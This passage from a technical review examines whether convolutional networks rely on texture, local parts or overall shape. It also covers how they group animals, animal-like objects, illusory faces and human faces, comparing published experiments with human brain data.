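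"Texture" also meant different things for different categories. For animals, Geirhos and colleagues mostly used close-ups of skin or fur, which contain no eyes or ears. For man-made objects, they often used many copies of the object side by side, so the "bottle" texture consists of whole bottles. The experiment therefore separates surface from shape fairly cleanly for animals, but for man-made objects the texture cue includes the shape of local parts. In the image of a cat with elephant skin, style transfer repaints the cat's face along with the rest of its body, so the answer "elephant" is weak evidence about how much the network uses a cat's eyes when they are clearly visible.

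The preference for texture depends heavily on the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. (The next section describes how networks trained to favour shape respond to objects that look like animals.)

### Silhouettes, scrambled parts and jagged edges

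Networks seem to make less use of outlines for animals than for artefacts. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. They then showed VGG-19 these pictures and, in a later experiment, the same silhouettes in solid black:

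| | 20 artefacts | 20 animals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong texture: correct shape among the top five answers | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong texture: average probability of the correct shape | 17.90% | 1.75% |
| Wrong texture: shape more probable than texture | 14 | 3 |
| Solid black: correct shape among the top five answers | 13 | 7 |

Baker and colleagues offer several explanations. A leopard's fur varies less than a sofa's upholstery, so texture is a more reliable guide to animals. Animals also bend and turn, so their outlines change from picture to picture. Different animals also tend to have similar local features, whereas a hammer's claw distinguishes it from other tools.

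The last explanation shows why these results are a poor measure of category grouping. A feature that otters and camels share would make the network's activations for the two animals more similar, but it doesn't help the network tell them apart, so a naming test doesn't measure it. Some of the wrong answers were still animals. VGG-19's top answer for a black porcupine was "bald eagle", and AlexNet's for a lion was "goose". Others were not animals, such as "warplane" for a bear whose outline was mostly straight lines.

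Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 could recognise and altered each in two ways to separate the effects of local contours and overall form. First they cut up the objects and rearranged the parts. The correct label stayed among the network's top five answers for five of the six, though its average probability fell by more than half. People recognised only 23% of the rearranged objects when they saw them for one second, and 37% with unlimited time.

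Then Baker and colleagues kept each object's overall form but made its outline finely jagged. People still recognised over 90% of the objects, but VGG-19's top five answers never included the correct one. They often included dogs with curly coats, such as poodles. A jagged contour apparently activates some of the same features as curly fur, which shows how hard it is to separate local shape from texture inside a network.

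Six pictures is a small sample, and only one of them, the camel, showed an animal. But a later experiment with simpler figures had a similar result. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) report in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* that networks trained to distinguish squares from circles classified a square as a circle if its sides were made up of small curved segments.

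### Networks that see only small patches

Local features are enough to label most ImageNet images. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that collect evidence for each class from small patches and ignore where the patches are. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, a BagNet had a top-5 accuracy of 87.6%, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it did as well as AlexNet.

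A patch of 33 by 33 pixels covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. It could contain one eye in a portrait, or the whole head of a dog on the far side of a lawn. A BagNet can therefore have eye-like features, and even face-like features for small faces, but it cannot detect whether a head is above a body. Its success is good evidence that classifying ImageNet images rarely requires information about how large parts are arranged, but does not show whether the network relies on texture or on the shape of small parts, since both fit inside a patch.

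This also does not prove that ordinary networks ignore larger structures. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture does not help with classification. A ResNet-50 reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 48.9% for a BagNet with 33-pixel patches and 10.0% for one with 9-pixel patches. The same ResNet design can therefore learn to use larger structures when its training requires them.

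### Objections to the conflict pictures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion. They note that the transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of contour, so an answer that matches the "texture" may be due to colour or contour. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so a network that adds up evidence from all positions receives much more evidence for the texture than for the shape. The comparison with people may also be skewed, because participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette.

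The objection about backgrounds has experimental support. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that removing the background texture from the same pictures gave every network tested, including an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, a shape bias. The bias was weaker when the objects were large or in different positions but remained above chance.

Kim and colleagues replaced the conflict pictures altogether. They collected 300 pictures for each of 20 categories, half of them easiest to recognise by shape (such as clocks) and half by texture (such as strawberries), and produced images that contain only the relevant cue. They then scored a network's sensitivity to each cue by how high the correct label ranked:

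$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for picture *i* among all the labels, so a correct label scores 1 if it is ranked first and 1/4 if it is ranked fourth. Texture made up 0.49 of a ResNet-50's total sensitivity, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the conflict pictures. By this measure, the network recognizes categories about equally well from either cue. But the shape and texture pictures show different categories, so the result doesn't indicate which cue the network would use for an animal that has both a distinctive face and distinctive fur.

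### Removing one cue at a time

A network may follow texture when the cues disagree and still depend on shape in ordinary photographs, where they agree. To measure this dependence, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. They cut the pictures into a grid of 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 squares and shuffled them, smoothed away fine texture with a filter that preserves strong edges, or removed the colour. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each network kept, with results for 20 people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second:

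| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (a transformer trained on images and text) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

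Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, which the finer shuffle destroys, and that better training reduces this reliance.

The drop to 27.6% is surprising because the squares in the finer grid are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches with which a BagNet does nearly as well as a ResNet-50. If ordinary networks worked like BagNets, the shuffle should have done little harm. So ordinary networks must either use structures larger than 37 pixels or be disrupted by the straight seams between the squares. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling adds such artefacts, and a ResNet-50 that classifies blacked-out patches as a crossword puzzle (section 5) is probably sensitive to them.

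The alterations were also unequal in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information in a picture, while a nearly identical smoothing filter left 52% of the texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that a larger drop in accuracy may simply reflect greater damage, so they devised a common scale to measure it.

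Their method describes each picture by a fixed set of handcrafted features, which record how much detail of various sizes each region contains. It then finds the combinations of features that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered pictures. In that space, it calculates

$$J = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

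where $z_i$ is the position of picture *i*, $\mu_k$ the average position of the $n_k$ pictures in category *k*, and $\mu$ the average of all pictures. *J* is high when the categories are far apart and the pictures within each are close together. If an alteration lowers *J* from 2.0 to 1.2, its SDI (semantic degradation index) is 0.4.

Jiang and colleagues compared blurring, which weakens texture, with a distortion that bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, at least with these two alterations.

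This reply doesn't quite contradict Burgert and colleagues, because bending and shuffling damage different things. A dog in a bent picture still has two eyes above its nose, so bending mainly affects the exact course of the contours. Blurring affects shape as well as texture. At one typical setting, it reduced one of Jiang and colleagues' two measures of shape to 57% of its original value, and it would weaken a small eye along with the fur around it. Their result is solid evidence that the networks need fine detail, but that detail includes small parts as well as surfaces.

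### The same pieces in a different order

The cleanest test of arrangement uses pairs of pictures made from the same pieces. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to produce sets of 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed in about 1% of pairs.

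ResNet-50 succeeded in 16.7% of pairs, the rate expected if it had an independent 41% chance of being right on each picture. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so features at the seams do not reveal the answer. Training on stylised images raised networks' shape bias considerably but hardly changed their scores on this test, so a high shape bias is not evidence that a network uses the arrangement of parts.

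Using a transformer did not guarantee a better score. Two transformers of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but the one trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6% and the one trained on images and text scored 77.8%.

Doshi and colleagues also compared activations. Few other experiments on arrangement measure similarity as well as naming. In ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces produced more similar activations than two wolves made from different pieces, at every layer. In a transformer trained on images and text, the two wolves produced more similar activations in the later layers than the wolf and the elephant did. Identical pieces are far more alike than a person's eye and a dog's eye, so we can't use this result to predict how similar the activations for people and dogs would be. But it confirms that shared parts can make two pictures similar in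 a convolutional network even when the whole objects look very different.

### Telling animals from objects

Two further studies tested which cues separate animals from objects in general. One used texforms, the kind of picture that Long, Yu and Konkle showed to people in a 2018 brain-imaging study. A program makes a texform by scrambling a photograph so that its local texture and coarse form remain but its clear contours disappear, and people can no longer tell what it shows. Doshi and Konkle (2023) report in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* that texforms of animals and objects still produce the same large-scale pattern of responses in the human visual cortex as the original photographs.

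Doshi and Konkle looked for this pattern in AlexNet. They trained a 20-by-20 grid of map units on the 4,096 activations of the layer before the output, so that neighbouring units respond to similar pictures. For each unit, they compared the average responses to 60 animals and 60 objects. The map of preferences was almost the same for texforms as for the original pictures, with a correlation of 0.93.

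Texture and coarse form are therefore enough for AlexNet to respond differently to animals and objects, even without recognisable faces. However, a correlation between maps doesn't measure the overall strength of the preferences. Texforms could produce the same pattern much more weakly, and recognisable eyes and heads might account for the difference in strength. The texforms may also have kept rounded, dark patches where the eyes were, which could activate a crude eye-like feature.

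The other study, *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks* (Verosky and Cheung, 2024), controlled for outline by using grey pictures of animals and objects that were either round or elongated, with brightness and other simple properties matched. It tested two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on images with text. Both separated animals from objects with an accuracy of 92% to 98%, so neither needed a difference in overall shape. The earlier layers represented round things similarly, and grouping by category appeared later, towards the output.

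Verosky and Cheung then filtered the pictures to keep only coarse or only fine detail. Accuracy fell to between 53% and 80% (chance is 50%), and the activations grouped the pictures by outline at every layer. Fur alone does not seem to separate animals from objects, because the pictures with fine detail should then have been easy, and outline alone cannot explain the networks' success on the matched pictures. Parts such as eyes, which combine a dark area with a sharp edge, might need both kinds of detail, but so might many other features. Some of the drop is probably due to the unfamiliar look of the filtered pictures, because the networks had learned from unfiltered photographs.

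### How large a part can be

Size explains much of the disagreement. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy with squares 75 pixels wide and 28% with squares 37 pixels wide. The finer grid has two and a half times as much seam between squares, which accounts for some of this difference. The rest suggests that many of the features this network relies on span more than a sixth of the picture's width but less than a third. A head in a photograph of a whole animal is often about that size.

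A texture bias is compatible with eye-like features, because an eye is a local part. It is small enough to fit in a BagNet's patch, and its appearance does not depend on where the rest of the body is. A network could use such features to group people with animals and still classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Sensitivity to an eye's round shape is therefore not evidence that the network represents the form of the whole animal.

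Face-like features are a harder case because they depend on arrangement. The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 (section 4) responds to a head facing left or right, but has connections that suppress its response to a jumble of the same parts. So a network can learn how parts are arranged within a head, even if it often fails, as ResNet-50 does, when an anagram rearranges a whole animal. Whether a face-like feature still responds after the image is shuffled should depend on the size of the face in the picture, which the published experiments did not control.

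Most of the networks with the strongest preference for local features are old or had only basic training. The ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62% of its accuracy after the finer shuffle, more than twice as much as the ResNet-50 with basic training. Larger structures such as whole heads may therefore contribute more to category grouping in recent convolutional networks than they did in AlexNet or VGG, though EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 still kept less than a quarter of their accuracy.

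## Lookalike objects, illusory faces and animal faces

A cow-shaped mug has eyes, a snout and legs, so it looks like an animal without being one. In photographs, these two properties nearly always occur together. Networks trained on ImageNet place the cow mug near ordinary objects rather than near cows, which suggests that eye-like and face-like features are not enough to group a picture with animals.

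### Objects made to look like animals

Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, tested this with 27 pictures in nine sets of three. Each set had an animal, an ordinary object and a lookalike (a zoomorphic object), such as a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring. The researchers ran the pictures through VGG-19 and GoogLeNet and made a dissimilarity matrix from each network's last layer. They then compared it with two ideal matrices, one that groups lookalikes with animals and one that groups them with objects. They did the same with the judgements of people who had arranged the pictures by similarity. The correlations were:

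| | Lookalikes grouped with animals | Lookalikes grouped with objects |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | −0.04 | 0.73 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.01 | 0.55 |
| People's judgements | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Brain scans of 16 people gave the opposite result. Activity in the ventral temporal cortex for lookalikes was closer to that for animals than to that for ordinary objects. This was true even when participants had to say whether the picture showed a living animal, and so answer "no" to every lookalike. The networks' grouping of lookalikes therefore differs from that in human visual cortex, but differs much less from people's considered judgements.

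The networks picked up some of the resemblance. In the last layer, a cow mug was more similar to the cow than to the other animals, and more similar to the plain mug than to the other objects. The match with the animal grouping rose to about 0.2 in the late layers of both networks, then fell back to around zero at the output, but the match with the object grouping was stronger throughout.

In the toy network from section 2, a picture can share an eye-like feature with animals and still be grouped with objects. A metal money box shaped like a dog might have activations of 0.8 for the eye-like channel, 0 for fur and 0.9 for metal edges. Its cosine similarity would then be 0.52 to the dog and 0.82 to the car. The person in that example has the same eye-like activation but a similarity of 0.85 to the dog, because the person has hardly any metal edges.

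### Training that does and does not change the result

Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, looked for a kind of training that would make a network group lookalikes with animals, as the visual cortex does. They tested differently trained networks on 33 pictures each of animals, lookalikes and ordinary objects, and compared the networks' output layers with the same two ideal groupings. All the networks were versions of AlexNet except CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

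| Training | Lookalikes grouped with animals | Lookalikes grouped with objects |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, then animals against objects | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| ImageNet, then faces, bodies and objects | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Ecoset (565 categories chosen to reflect everyday life) | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet, with feedback connections added | 0.09 | 0.60 |
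| CLIP | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet, then lookalikes labelled as objects | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet, then lookalikes labelled as animals | 0.57 | 0.16 |

Only explicitly training networks to classify lookalikes as animals reversed the grouping. Training on human and animal faces and bodies did not, although it rewarded the network for recognising the parts that lookalikes imitate. Training on stylised images, which makes networks rely more on shape (section 7), did not reverse it either, so a preference for texture is not the main reason networks group a cow mug with other mugs.

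CLIP placed lookalikes halfway between the two groups. When Duyck and colleagues fed its output to a captioning program, the program described the cow mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it. For seven of the nine lookalikes from the earlier study, the caption mentioned both an animal and an object, though sometimes as two separate things. CLIP differs from AlexNet in both its training images and its objective, so its result doesn't prove that language is responsible.

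The network trained to classify lookalikes as animals also matched the brain better. In the front part of the ventral temporal cortex, its dissimilarity matrix had an average correlation of 0.18 with the participants' matrices, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary AlexNet. The other kinds of training brought no such improvement.

Feedback in the brain probably doesn't explain the difference between networks and people. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that the first responses to lookalikes already resembled those to animals. Signals reflecting their identity as objects were weaker and came later. This agrees with the failure of the AlexNet with feedback connections. Duyck and colleagues think people probably learn to treat lookalikes as animals in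 childhood, when children often see toys and picture-like objects before the real animals, but they note that evolution could have produced the same bias.

### What lookalikes reveal about face-like features

These results are good evidence that face-like features are not enough to make an ImageNet network group a picture with animals, at least near its output. Lookalikes have eyes, mouths and limbs, yet the network groups them with objects that have none. The features may still have some effect, but a lookalike also shares its material, its function-related parts and often its plain background with ordinary objects, and those similarities may outweigh it.

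The training method supports this reading. Duyck and colleagues retrained only the last two of AlexNet's eight layers and left the convolutional layers unchanged. The network still learned to classify new lookalikes as animals, so the convolutional layers must already have carried information that separates many lookalikes from ordinary objects. An ordinary ImageNet network has this information but does not use it to group lookalikes with animals.

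However, some of that information may have nothing to do with animals. The training pictures of lookalikes came from a Google search, while the pictures of animals and ordinary objects came from the Caltech-256 collection. The network could have partly learned to recognise the style of the search results, such as that of product photographs. A control with ordinary objects from the same search would have ruled this out.

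Freezing the early layers also makes the failure of face and body training less conclusive, because the training could change how the network combined its existing features but could not create better eye or face detectors. However, Duyck and colleagues tested an AlexNet trained on faces as an additional check, and it did not group lookalikes with animals either.

The distances between categories make the size of the reversal easier to judge. A network retrained to choose between two answers has only two output units, and the correlation between two lists of two numbers can only be 1 or −1, so each comparison shows only whether two pictures fall on the same side of the boundary. After training on lookalikes as animals, the average distance from lookalikes was 0.53 to animals and 1.47 to objects, on a scale where 1 is the average for all pairs. If the network sorted real animals and ordinary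 objects almost perfectly, about three quarters of the lookalikes must have landed on the animal side. After training on animals and objects without lookalikes, the distances were 1.62 to animals and 0.38 to objects, which implies that about a fifth of the lookalikes still landed on the animal side.

Applying the result directly to people is risky. ImageNet has classes for mugs and teapots, so a network trained on it should respond strongly to the mug in a cow mug. ImageNet has no general class for a person, and a photograph of a face may contain few features that pull it towards another group. The same eye-like feature could then have a large effect on the position of a person but little effect on that of a mug. The eyes on a mug are also often painted dots, which may only weakly activate a detector trained on photographs. Editing the eyes out of lookalikes and measuring whether they move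 further from animals would show how much the feature contributes to their position.

### Seeing faces in things

Lookalike objects usually imitate a whole animal. In face pareidolia, people see a face in an object that has none, such as a power socket, and the object only has to suggest eyes and a mouth. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) tests whether detectors trained on real faces make the same mistake. The researchers collected 5,000 pictures of illusory faces from the internet and marked where each face appeared. They tested two versions of RetinaFace, a convolutional detector trained on human faces, one built on ResNet50 and the other on the smaller MobileNet.

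The detectors missed most of the illusory faces. Hamilton and colleagues then trained them further on different kinds of face. The table gives average precision, a score that is high when a detector finds most of the faces with few false alarms:

| Further training | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
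| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Training on animal faces closed half of the gap between human-face training and illusory-face training with ResNet50, but only 29% of it with MobileNet. The animal pictures covered 334 species, whose faces vary far more in colour and structure than human faces do. A detector trained to find them all probably learns a looser face pattern, such as two dark spots above a third, that more objects match. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people see illusory faces partly because their ancestors needed to notice animals.

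This is evidence that animal faces share features with illusory faces, but it does not show that human faces share them to the same degree. When Hamilton and colleagues plotted one detector's features in two dimensions, animal and illusory faces clustered together, apart from human faces. That detector had just been trained on animal and illusory faces, which may have drawn them together, and such plots do not preserve distances well. Still, the human-trained detectors' poor performance suggests that features learned only from human faces can be too narrow for detecting other face-like patterns.

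Hamilton and colleagues also give a simple mathematical account of why a face requires more than eye-like features. Their model divides a face into four regions, for two eyes, a nose and a mouth. Features occur at random in the picture, each type at an average rate of λ per region. The model detects a face if every region contains exactly one feature of the right type and none of the three wrong types. The chance of exactly one right feature is $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$, and the chance of no wrong ones is $e^{-3\lambda}$. Multiplying these and repeating for all four regions gives

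$$P(\text{face}) = \left(\lambda e^{-\lambda} \cdot e^{-3\lambda}\right)^4 = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}$$

This probability is highest at λ = 0.25, where about one picture in 14,000 contains a face. It falls to one in 356,000 at λ = 0.05, because there are too few features. At λ = 1 it is one in 8.9 million, because almost every region also contains something that does not belong there, so a picture crowded with eye-like spots is unlikely to contain a face. Both people and the retrained detectors reported the most faces in noise images of medium complexity. The model predicts this peak, but many other models of face detection would too.

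### Where illusory faces fall in a network

Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, measured how networks group illusory faces, which detection scores do not show. They used 96 pictures, 32 each of real faces, illusory faces and matched objects without a face, and trained five VGG16 networks on different combinations of tasks. For each layer, they calculated how well its dissimilarity matrix matched a grouping of illusory faces with real faces, controlling for a grouping of illusory faces with objects, and vice versa. They also made occlusion maps to find which regions pushed a network towards the answer "face". The last two columns of the table give the average share of pixels in the eye and mouth regions that did so.

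| Trained to recognise | Best match, grouped with faces | Best match, grouped with objects | Eyes | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object categories | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Individual people | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Individual people, and whether a picture shows an object | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Individual people and object categories | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The network trained only on object categories, which is the closest to an ImageNet classifier, grouped illusory faces more with real faces than with objects until its last few layers, where it grouped them more with objects. Bracci and colleagues' lookalikes also came closest to animals shortly before the output, although in their networks the object grouping was always stronger. A resemblance to faces can therefore affect a network's middle layers without showing in its final output.

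Training only to recognise individual people made the network less susceptible to illusory faces. It separated real faces sharply from everything else, including illusory ones. The features that distinguish one person from another apparently do not connect faces with face-like objects, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to connect people with dogs.

The occlusion results fit poorly with the idea that eye-like features connect the categories in object-trained networks. Only the network trained on both individual people and object categories relied strongly on the eyes. In the object-only network, the eye region supported the answer "object" more than "face" (0.56 against 0.42), while the mouth region clearly supported "face". Occlusion can underestimate paired features such as eyes (section 5), but this limitation also applied to the network with both kinds of training, which still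 showed a large effect.

Human brain activity also groups illusory faces mostly with objects. Gupta and Dobs reanalysed recordings of the magnetic fields produced by 22 people's brains. The match with a grouping of illusory faces with real faces peaked at 0.08, 165 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The match with a grouping of illusory faces with objects peaked at 0.20, at 255 milliseconds. The visual cortex groups a cow mug with animals much more strongly than it groups a surprised-looking power socket with faces.

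### Animals in clouds

Unlike a power socket, a cloud can have the outline of an animal but no clear eyes or fur. In *Diamonds in the Sky*, Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) cut 250 clouds out of 50 photographs of the sky and ran them through CLIP and OneFormer, a system that finds and outlines objects. Neither model detected an animal in any of the clouds. In one cloud, 60% of survey participants saw the sheep or horse that the researchers' own method had predicted.

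That method uses an image generator to make each cloud look more like one of nine animals while keeping the changes inside the cloud. The researchers then blend the result with the original and look for the smallest change at which OneFormer recognises the animal with a confidence of at least 0.8. They keep the picture only if it still closely resembles the cloud. OneFormer recognised the animal in 270 of 2,250 attempts, and 60 attempts, from 23 different clouds, passed all the tests.

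For those clouds, a fairly small change was enough to take the system from no detection to a confident one, so the original outline may have activated some animal features too weakly to produce a detection. Because the experiment measured only detections, it doesn't show whether the activations for a horse-shaped cloud were already closer to those for horses than to those for other clouds. It does suggest that a vague outline alone rarely leads these systems to detect an animal, which is consistent with the weak performance of older networks on animal silhouettes (section 7).

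### Human and animal faces in face-selective units

Real animal faces test more directly than mugs and clouds whether faces lead networks to group people with animals. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) searched 35 trained networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, for units selective for faces, bodies and scenes. They used pictures that neuroscientists use to find the corresponding brain regions. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to each of five other kinds of picture, with a t-value above 7 in every comparison (the probability of this happening by chance in a single test is about 7 in a trillion), and kept its preference on a second set of pictures. All the trained networks had such units.

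None of 20 untrained networks met this standard for faces, bodies and scenes, and several had no unit above the threshold. When Dipani and Ratan Murty lowered the threshold to 3, they found some units, but the units' preferences did not consistently hold in the second set. This casts doubt on the face units that Baek and colleagues reported in untrained networks, although those units also preferred faces in other image sets (section 4). Dipani and Ratan Murty's stricter procedure is better at excluding units that show a preference in one image set by chance.

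The researchers then compared the trained units with the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Eight people had seen the same 515 photographs of everyday scenes in a scanner. For each photograph, Dipani and Ratan Murty averaged the responses over the region, or over a network's face-selective units, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages. Measurement noise lowers such a correlation, so they corrected it with

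$$\tilde r = \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{r_{11}\, r_{22}}}$$

where $r_{12}$ is the raw correlation and $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ measure how well each system's responses agree with themselves when the pictures are repeated. A network always gives the same response, so its value is 1. If the raw correlation is 0.6 and the brain's reliability is 0.81, the corrected value is 0.67.

The median corrected correlation between two people was 0.98. The best network, a transformer, fell 0.32 short of this. The networks also differed from one another, and searching with a second set of pictures found largely different units in the same network. The label "face-selective" therefore covers units with quite different responses.

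One of the clearest differences concerned animals. The networks' face-selective units responded much more strongly to human faces than to animal faces, and the gap was larger than in the fusiform face area. Dipani and Ratan Murty first noticed this in one person and one ResNet-50, then confirmed it with seven other people, ten other networks and new photographs. Their test amounts to a difference between two differences:

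$$D = (h - a)_{\text{network}} - (h - a)_{\text{brain}}$$

Here *h* and *a* are the average responses to human and animal faces, on a scale that makes networks and brains comparable. With invented values of 1.5 and 0.3 for the network and 1.1 and 0.7 for the brain, *D* is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. A positive value means that the response advantage for human faces over animal faces is larger in the network than in the brain.

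This limits the claim that faces unite humans and animals in these networks. Units that strongly prefer human faces help to separate people from dogs, although they can still respond somewhat to dogs. Prince and colleagues found that removing face-selective units from a self-supervised AlexNet harmed the recognition of several dog breeds (section 6), so recognising animals evidently depends on some of these units. The selection method may also exaggerate the preference for human faces. Searching with one set of face pictures favours units tuned to those pictures and would miss a weaker but more general eye detector. Most of the overlap between people and animals could be in units that nobody would label face-selective.

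An ablation experiment in the same study supports that possibility. Dipani and Ratan Murty fitted models to predict the responses of each point in a brain region from all the units in a layer, from all except the selective units, or from the selective units alone. Removing the selective units hardly reduced accuracy, while using only those units reduced it substantially, so the information useful for predicting the brain's responses was spread widely over the layer.

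The researchers fitted a new prediction model each time they removed units, so the remaining units could compensate, as with a new probe (section 2). The experiment did not test whether the network itself depends on the removed units for classification or grouping. The result means other units carried much the same information about the brain's responses. If the same is true of the grouping of people and animals, silencing only the units that pass a test for faces would underestimate how much face-like features contribute.

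### Do faces explain the division in the brain?

In the human visual cortex, animals and inanimate objects produce clearly different patterns of activity. *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex* (2026) mapped this division with pictures from 720 categories and found that the regions selective for faces and bodies fit smoothly into the zones that respond more strongly to animate things. Faces and bodies might therefore account for the whole division.

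In the most direct test, *The role of animal faces in the animate-inanimate distinction*, Proklova and Goodale (2020) scanned people looking at animals with faces, animals without faces and inanimate objects, keeping other visual differences small. When they left out the animals with faces, the division between animals and objects almost disappeared in one analysis. In a second analysis, parts of the cortex they studied still carried information about agency, meaning an animal's ability to move and think. Proklova and Goodale conclude that faces contribute to the division because they signal agency, rather than because of their visual features. This explanation does not easily apply to an ImageNet network, which has no labels for agency.

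Ritchie and colleagues (2021), in *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex*, give more weight to appearance, attributing the cortex's ranking of animals from more to less animal-like (section 2) to how much an animal's face and body look like a human's. In the published reviews of the preprint, one referee objected that the study concentrated on regions selected for their response to faces and bodies, where faces and bodies were likely to explain the results. Another pointed out that animals that look more like people also tend to resemble them in other ways, such as behavior.

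Other studies suggest that appearance and agency both matter. *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex* found that a network-based score for how animal-like a picture looks and people's ratings of agency explained separate parts of the brain's animacy ranking, and together explained all of it. *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex* found regions that responded more strongly to animals even when each animal was paired with an object of similar shape, such as a snake with a rope, so overall shape does not fully explain the response to animals.

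In *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) controlled visual features more strictly than any of these studies. They used an image generator to make pictures that look like an animal one way up and an object when rotated, such as a dog that becomes a boot. Both versions contain the same pixels, so colour, texture and curvature barely differ. In a memory test, participants saw five such pictures and, three seconds later, had to spot which one had changed. They were 3.7 percentage points more accurate when an animal replaced an object, or the reverse, than when the replacement was of the same kind. In a search test, participants found an animal among objects, or an object among animals, 108 milliseconds faster than a target surrounded by its own kind.

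Two controls make simpler explanations unlikely. When Boger and Firestone replaced the pictures with blurry-looking silhouettes that kept only their orientation and proportions, the advantage shrank from 76 milliseconds to 2, which was not statistically significant. Written words such as "dog" and "boot" produced no advantage, so knowing what the pictures represented was not enough. The participants may have distinguished natural things from man-made ones rather than animals from objects, because all the objects were man-made.

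A simple eye-like feature cannot easily explain these results. A dark disc in a lighter surround looks the same after rotation, so a detector for it should respond about equally to the dog and the boot. Rotation does change how the disc relates to the other parts and whether the viewer recognises an animal. The same pictures could help test networks. If a network grouped the dog with other animals but the boot with other objects, it would have to be using the orientation or arrangement of features as well as their presence.
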